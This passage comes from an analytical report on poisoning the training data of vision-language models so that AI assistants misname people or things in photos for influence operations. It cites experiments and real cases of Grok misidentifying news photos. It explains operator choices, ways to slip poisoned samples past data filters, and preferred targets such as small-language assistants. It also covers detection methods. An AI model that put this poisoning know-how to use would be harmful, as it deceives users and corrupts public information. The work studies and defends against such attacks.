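| Altering the input to a VLM | no | yes | yes |
| Poisoning an image classifier | yes | yes | no |
| Poisoning a text-only language model | yes | no | yes |
| Poisoning a VLM | yes | yes | yes |

Only the poisoning of vision-language models meets all three criteria. Reach matters most to an influence operation. To spread a falsehood with a jailbreak, an operator would have to persuade every user to paste it, whereas a poisoned assistant gives the false answer to anyone who asks. The experiments support this: poisoned models misnamed people in unaltered photos under several wordings of the question.

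The ratings are fairly crude, though. Xu and colleagues chose the criteria themselves and scored each one only yes or no. They rate altered inputs as having reach on image classifiers but not on VLMs, although the attacker has to tamper with the picture in both cases. They rate the poisoning of text-only models as easy to spot because anyone can read the poisoned text, but that holds only for datasets small enough for people to check.

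Reach in this sense also doesn't measure how many people will ask. *Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, cites estimates of about 6.7 million daily users for Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. If one in ten of them asked about a picture on a given day, and one picture in 10,000 showed the person the operator had chosen, 67 people a day would get the false name, or about 24,000 a year. The real shares are unknown, but a poisoned assistant reaches only people who already want to know about its subject, while a post in a news feed also reaches people who never asked.

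### The operator chooses the subject

Between them, the two teams made models give false answers about a president, a dashboard light, cars, traffic lights, food and video games. Xu and colleagues say their method would work for other kinds of persuasion, and that they tested only four tasks because they lacked the computing power for more.

The choice is narrower than this list suggests, because a clean-label text has to be true of some picture. That rules out claims such as "the election was stolen". But an operator might be able to make an assistant describe peaceful marches in a particular city as riots, by using doctored photos of real riots with honest captions. Neither team tested pictures of events or places, so this is a guess. It might not work because the encoder may group photos of marches in one city less tightly than photos of one face.

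The operator also has to choose subjects in advance, because poisoned data has no effect until a developer has trained a model on it and released that model. This makes the attack useless for breaking news but suitable for subjects that will still matter in a year, such as a politician, a disputed border, a vaccine package or a brand of baby milk.

Faces raise a further problem because some models decline to name people. Before preference training, InternVL3.5-8B named Biden in none of Jian and Yang's 200 test photos of him, and the smaller InternVL3.5-1B named him in 15%. Qwen3-VL-8B named him in 68%. Jian and Yang attribute the low InternVL figures mainly to refusals. Deployed products refuse too. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* reports that Google Lens, an image search tool, often replied "Results for people are limited" when a journalist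 tried to identify people in deepfaked videos.

An operator can't make an assistant misname a person it always refuses to name. But refusals vary, even between one company's products. Google Search's AI Mode was more willing to answer the same journalist. It misidentified Jorge Ramos, a former anchor at the Spanish-language network Univision, as CNN's Anderson Cooper.

Refusals to name people can also weaken during training. Jian and Yang trained the InternVL models on their Biden pairs with unaltered pictures. Afterwards, the larger model still named him in only 15% of his photos, up from none, and the smaller one in 46.5%, up from 15%. This is probably because every such pair marks an answer containing a name as the better one. A poisoned pair has the same text, so it probably teaches a model to name people as well as teaching it the wrong name.

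A policy on faces doesn't cover food, medicine or street scenes, so refusals mostly push an operator away from people and towards things.

Misnaming a famous person is also riskier for the operator, because users are more likely to notice. If an assistant called the president of the United States by his predecessor's name, someone would post a screenshot within hours, and the developer could correct the error. Few users would notice a wrong name for a deputy mayor, but few would ask the assistant to identify one. For most targets, an attack that fooled more users would probably also draw more complaints.

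Some health claims avoid this trade-off, because many people ask about a rash or a pill and few could recognise a false reply. But such claims may be of little use to an operation that wants to change votes.

### People ask assistants about pictures and trust the reply

Since March 2025, X users have been able to ask Grok a question by tagging it in a reply, and many do this to check news. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war in June 2025. In these posts, people asked Grok to verify what they were seeing, and its answers were often inaccurate or contradicted one another.

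Less is known about how common the habit is. Michigan Public (2025), an American radio broadcaster, reports a Reuters Institute survey in which about 7% of people across dozens of countries used AI to get news. It adds that neither the social networks nor the chatbot makers had shared data on how often people ask about current events. The 7% covers all news use, so questions about pictures must be a smaller share. The survey is more than a year old, so the figure may well be higher now.

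The best evidence that people trust AI assistants to identify images comes from two photos of hunger in Gaza, which DW examined in August 2025. An X account with nearly 2 million followers had shared one of them, which showed a girl begging for food. When a user asked Grok to verify the photo, it answered that the girl was a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq on 10 August 2014. An Associated Press photographer had actually taken the picture in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Many users repeated Grok's answer and dismissed the photo as misinformation, and some used such answers to argue that the hunger was less severe than reported.

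The other photo, of a malnourished boy and his mother, appeared in a post by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Grok attributed it to a hospital in Yemen in 2016, and users repeated that claim throughout the replies to Sanders's post.

*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the fact-checking outlet Factnameh, describes the same pattern during the war with Iran in 2026. After a strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February, users asked Grok about footage from the site. Grok misidentified the videos as footage of a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. According to Factnameh, people often took Grok's wrong answers as confirmation and passed them on.

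These cases don't show that the answers changed anyone's mind. Some of the people who repeated Grok's claim about the Gaza photo may already have believed that the hunger was exaggerated. But a campaign also needs to give its existing supporters something to cite, and a planted answer that sounds like an independent check could help them in arguments.

Grok is unusual because its replies on X are public, so one false answer can reach thousands of people, including some who know it is false. A private answer to one user can persuade only that person, but nobody else sees it to correct it. The experiments on belief suggest that such an answer would often mislead someone who didn't already know the subject.

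Users could also lose trust in an assistant that misreads photos, which would make it a poor tool for an influence operation. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly said that an altered photo from Trump's White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was authentic. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that users mocked it.

### The falsehood passes for an ordinary error

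Assistants get news photos wrong so often that a mistake caused by poisoned data would not seem strange. For CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on ten photos by professional news photographers. The researchers asked whether each photo was real, and for its location, date and source. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the location, date and photographer. Every chatbot also called at least one real photo AI-generated.

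That test predates the current models, but reports from 2026 show the errors have continued. In February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking major chatbots about the claims it was checking, and it recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the chatbots it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Full Fact chose claims that were already causing confusion, so the 39 errors don't give a general error rate.

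None of these errors is known to come from poisoning, and the reports give simpler explanations for several. According to the Tow Center, most of the chatbots it tested turn a picture into a written description and search the web for it, but many photos can fit the same description. ChatGPT's o4-mini misidentified a photo of an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco as one from wartime Ukraine, probably because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes pictures from both places. Grok mistook Valencia for Venice in a photo of floods because it gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt.

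A false caption can also mislead an assistant. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a video of a fire near Glasgow's main station that someone posted on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Grok repeated the claim and later accepted that it was wrong.

Web search may not correct a planted error, because these chatbots can base their searches on their own description of an image. A poisoned model that described a photo of Trump as "Joe Biden at a podium" would search for pages about Biden and find plenty. The Tow Center saw a similar problem with ordinary mistakes, where one wrong conclusion often led to others. A search that compares the picture itself with pictures online doesn't depend on the model's description. The researchers thought that GPT-5 ran such searches, but not consistently.

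These weaknesses make poisoning easier to hide. If somebody noticed that an assistant kept misnaming an opposition leader, the developer would probably blame the same weaknesses and might never look at the training data. However, assistants already produce false accounts of news photos without being poisoned, so an operator can often wait for a useful error and spread it. Poisoning is worth the effort only if the operator needs a particular falsehood to appear reliably.

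### Telling an implanted error from an ordinary one

An investigator can check whether the wrong answers always point the same way, whether they persist when the question changes, and whether a model trained without the suspect data makes the same mistake.

An implanted error has a fixed direction, whereas a model that doesn't know a face may vary its answers. Suppose that such a model chose at random among five plausible wrong names each time. The chance of getting the same wrong name for ten different photos would then be

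(1/5)⁹ ≈ 1 in 2 million

since the first photo can get any of the names and the other nine have to match it. Ten identical errors would therefore rule out random guessing, but not an ordinary cause. The Tow Center gave its chatbots a photo of Pope Leo XIV, who had been elected that May, and most of them named one of his predecessors, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI. The researchers suggest that pictures of Leo were still scarce next to those of earlier popes. An assistant with that gap in its training could call Leo "Francis" in photo after photo without anyone having planted the name.

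The errors with the popes came from chatbots made by several companies, which also points to an ordinary cause. Doctored pictures work less well on models other than the one they were designed for, so an attack would more likely show up strongly in one assistant and weakly or not at all in others. This test isn't conclusive, since several companies might train on the same poisoned data. Disagreement between assistants doesn't prove an attack either, because two assistants can make unrelated mistakes about the same picture. Gemini described a photo of the graves dug for the girls killed in Minab as showing victims of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, while Grok gave a different wrong origin, according to an article reposted by SztupY (2026).

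An error that persists was not necessarily planted, because ordinary errors can persist too. The errors that Jian and Yang planted survived changes in the question, while some answers in the Tow Center's test changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot of a photo instead of a downloaded copy. But DW found that Grok also gave its answer about Yemen in French, and The Sun Malaysia reports that Grok repeated a false claim about the origin of a Gaza photo after users had challenged it. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also misidentified that photo.

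Those repeated answers were about single photos, but an implanted error should affect almost every photo of its subject. A better test of Grok would have used 20 other photos of hungry children in Gaza. If Grok had placed most of them in Yemen, the model would have had a problem with the whole subject. If it had misplaced only the original photo, the likely cause would be a bad match for that picture or an earlier reply that Grok had found and repeated.

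The strongest evidence of poisoning comes from comparing the model with a clean one, but only the developer can do this properly. Outsiders don't have the training data or, for most popular assistants, the weights. Even the developer has to suspect particular examples before it can train a copy without them, and retraining a large model is expensive.

A developer could use an earlier version of the same assistant as a cheaper substitute. The three models in Jian and Yang's transfer tests called Trump "Biden" in at most one of 200 photos before Jian and Yang trained them. If such a model began making this error most of the time after an update, the developer would know to examine the data added for that update. This doesn't work for someone like Leo, because the earlier version's training data didn't show him as pope.

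Even a clean comparison shows only that the data caused the error, and someone might have mislabelled a folder of photos by accident. To prove an attack, an investigator would need to find the poison samples and show that somebody had altered them. If the original photos are still online, comparing the pixels would reveal the changes. For samples made as in Shadowcast, the investigator could also run each picture through the assistant's encoder and look for photos of one person whose encoded features resemble another person's.

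### Getting examples into the data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that they could have poisoned about 40,000 captioned pictures, or 0.01% of the public LAION-400M collection, for $60. They told the maintainers of the affected collections and recommended defences, so that price reflects how exposed the data was at the time and may not hold now.

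Collections like LAION-400M are mostly used for pretraining, when models learn from raw web material. Shadowcast relies on samples added later, because its pixel changes exploit an encoder that already exists. An operator who wants to use clean labels therefore needs access to fine-tuning or preference data. A few dozen to a few hundred samples were enough at that stage in the experiments, but developers check this data more carefully.

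Routine image processing would not reliably remove the poison. The attack still worked on all four tasks when Xu and colleagues randomly resized and cropped the training pictures, and on three when they compressed the pictures as JPEGs. Allowing for the compression in advance improved the attack's results in most cases.

Selection is a greater obstacle. If a developer kept one candidate example in 20, an operator who needed 50 poisoned examples in the final set would have to supply about 1,000, assuming the filter treated them like any others. A thousand pictures of the same politician from one source would look odd. Developers also often remove near-duplicates and balance their data by topic, which could remove more of the poisoned examples.

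The operator also doesn't know which model will learn from the data. The makers of the most popular assistants don't publish their encoders, so an operator targeting one of those assistants would have to make the doctored pictures with a different model. Doing so weakened Shadowcast and mostly stopped DPOison-VL from making models misname people.

Developers select data afresh for each new model, and later training on clean data can weaken the effect of earlier poisoning. But they also reuse public datasets, sometimes for years, so poisoned samples that remain in a popular dataset could reach many models without further work by the operator. Once a model is released, the operator can easily check whether the attack worked by uploading a photo and asking about it.

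The operator's easiest targets therefore have the smallest audiences. A small company that fine-tunes a public model on pictures from several sources uses an encoder that anyone can download, and it probably has few people to inspect the data. Its assistant might have a few thousand users. A company with hundreds of millions of users can keep its encoder private, filter its data with other models and pay people to look for strange behaviour.

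An insider could get around most of these obstacles. A contractor who writes or grades training examples for a large developer might learn which model the examples will train, and could spread poisoned ones over many batches. An operator would have to recruit such a person, though, and might find better uses for them.

### Cheaper ways to spread the same falsehood

On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed at least 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander named Ahmed Al Ahmed disarmed one of them. A website created the same day gave the hero's name as Edward Crabtree. Atkinson (2025), writing for the Australian news agency AAP in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the false name to that site. *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, from the Australian Computer Society (ACS), reports that Grok repeatedly told users that Crabtree, who doesn't exist, had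 disarmed the gunman.

An assistant gave the wrong name for a real person in the news, which is almost exactly what entity misidentification is meant to achieve. The error was consistent and politically slanted, since the false name removed a Muslim man from the story. This took a web page and less than two days. These reports don't show who made the site or whether an organised effort was behind it, so it may not have been an influence operation.

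Grok also made errors about Ahmed that nobody seems to have planted. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, Grok identified a photo of him after his injury as one of an Israeli hostage, and described the video of him tackling the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. Anyone could have exploited these errors, although an operator couldn't have planned them.

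Some operators may already be publishing on a large scale to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, and researchers have suggested that it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

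Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They questioned four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They concluded that chatbots draw on such sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject. This explanation also fits the Bondi case, since little had been published about Ahmed in the first hours. If they are right, flooding the web works poorly for well-covered subjects, and poisoning might have an advantage there.

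The table compares the two methods.

| | Websites for assistants to find | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it works | Hours or days | Until a developer trains and releases a model |
| Access needed | The open web | Fine-tuning or preference data |
| Knowledge of the model | None | At least a similar image encoder |
| Works best when | Few reliable sources exist | Few correct examples are in the training data |
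| Who can trace it | Anyone who finds the page | Mainly the developer |
| How it ends | Better sources appear, or the developer blocks the site | The developer corrects or replaces the model |

Secrecy is the clearest advantage of poisoning. AAP published its correction the day after the Bondi attack because the source of the false name was public. If an assistant were poisoned, a fact-checker would find the false answer but not its source. Public falsehoods can also fade, as in the Full Fact project, where some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing the project's articles. A planted misidentification might survive such coverage, since new articles about Trump don't change how a model identifies him in a photo.

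The concealment these attacks offer has some value to an influence operation, but operators can also hide by registering a website under a false name or posting from fake accounts. If someone exposes one site, they can open another. A developer that found poison samples, however, could remove them for good and warn everyone else who used the same data.

Posting a false picture is also a simpler alternative to poisoning. Whoever altered the photo of the White House dinner needed no access to any model, yet Grok still confirmed the fake as genuine. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot found the evidence insufficient, so users who asked more than one assistant could find out that something was wrong.

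Poisoning would make the most sense for an operator with plenty of time and a subject that will stay in the news for years but gets little coverage. One plausible target is an assistant for speakers of a small language, built by fine-tuning a public model. An operator who wanted that assistant to misname a local opposition figure would know its image encoder because the base model is public. The training data would contain few correctly labeled photos of the figure to counteract the poison, and few fact-checkers working in the language would be likely to notice the wrong name.
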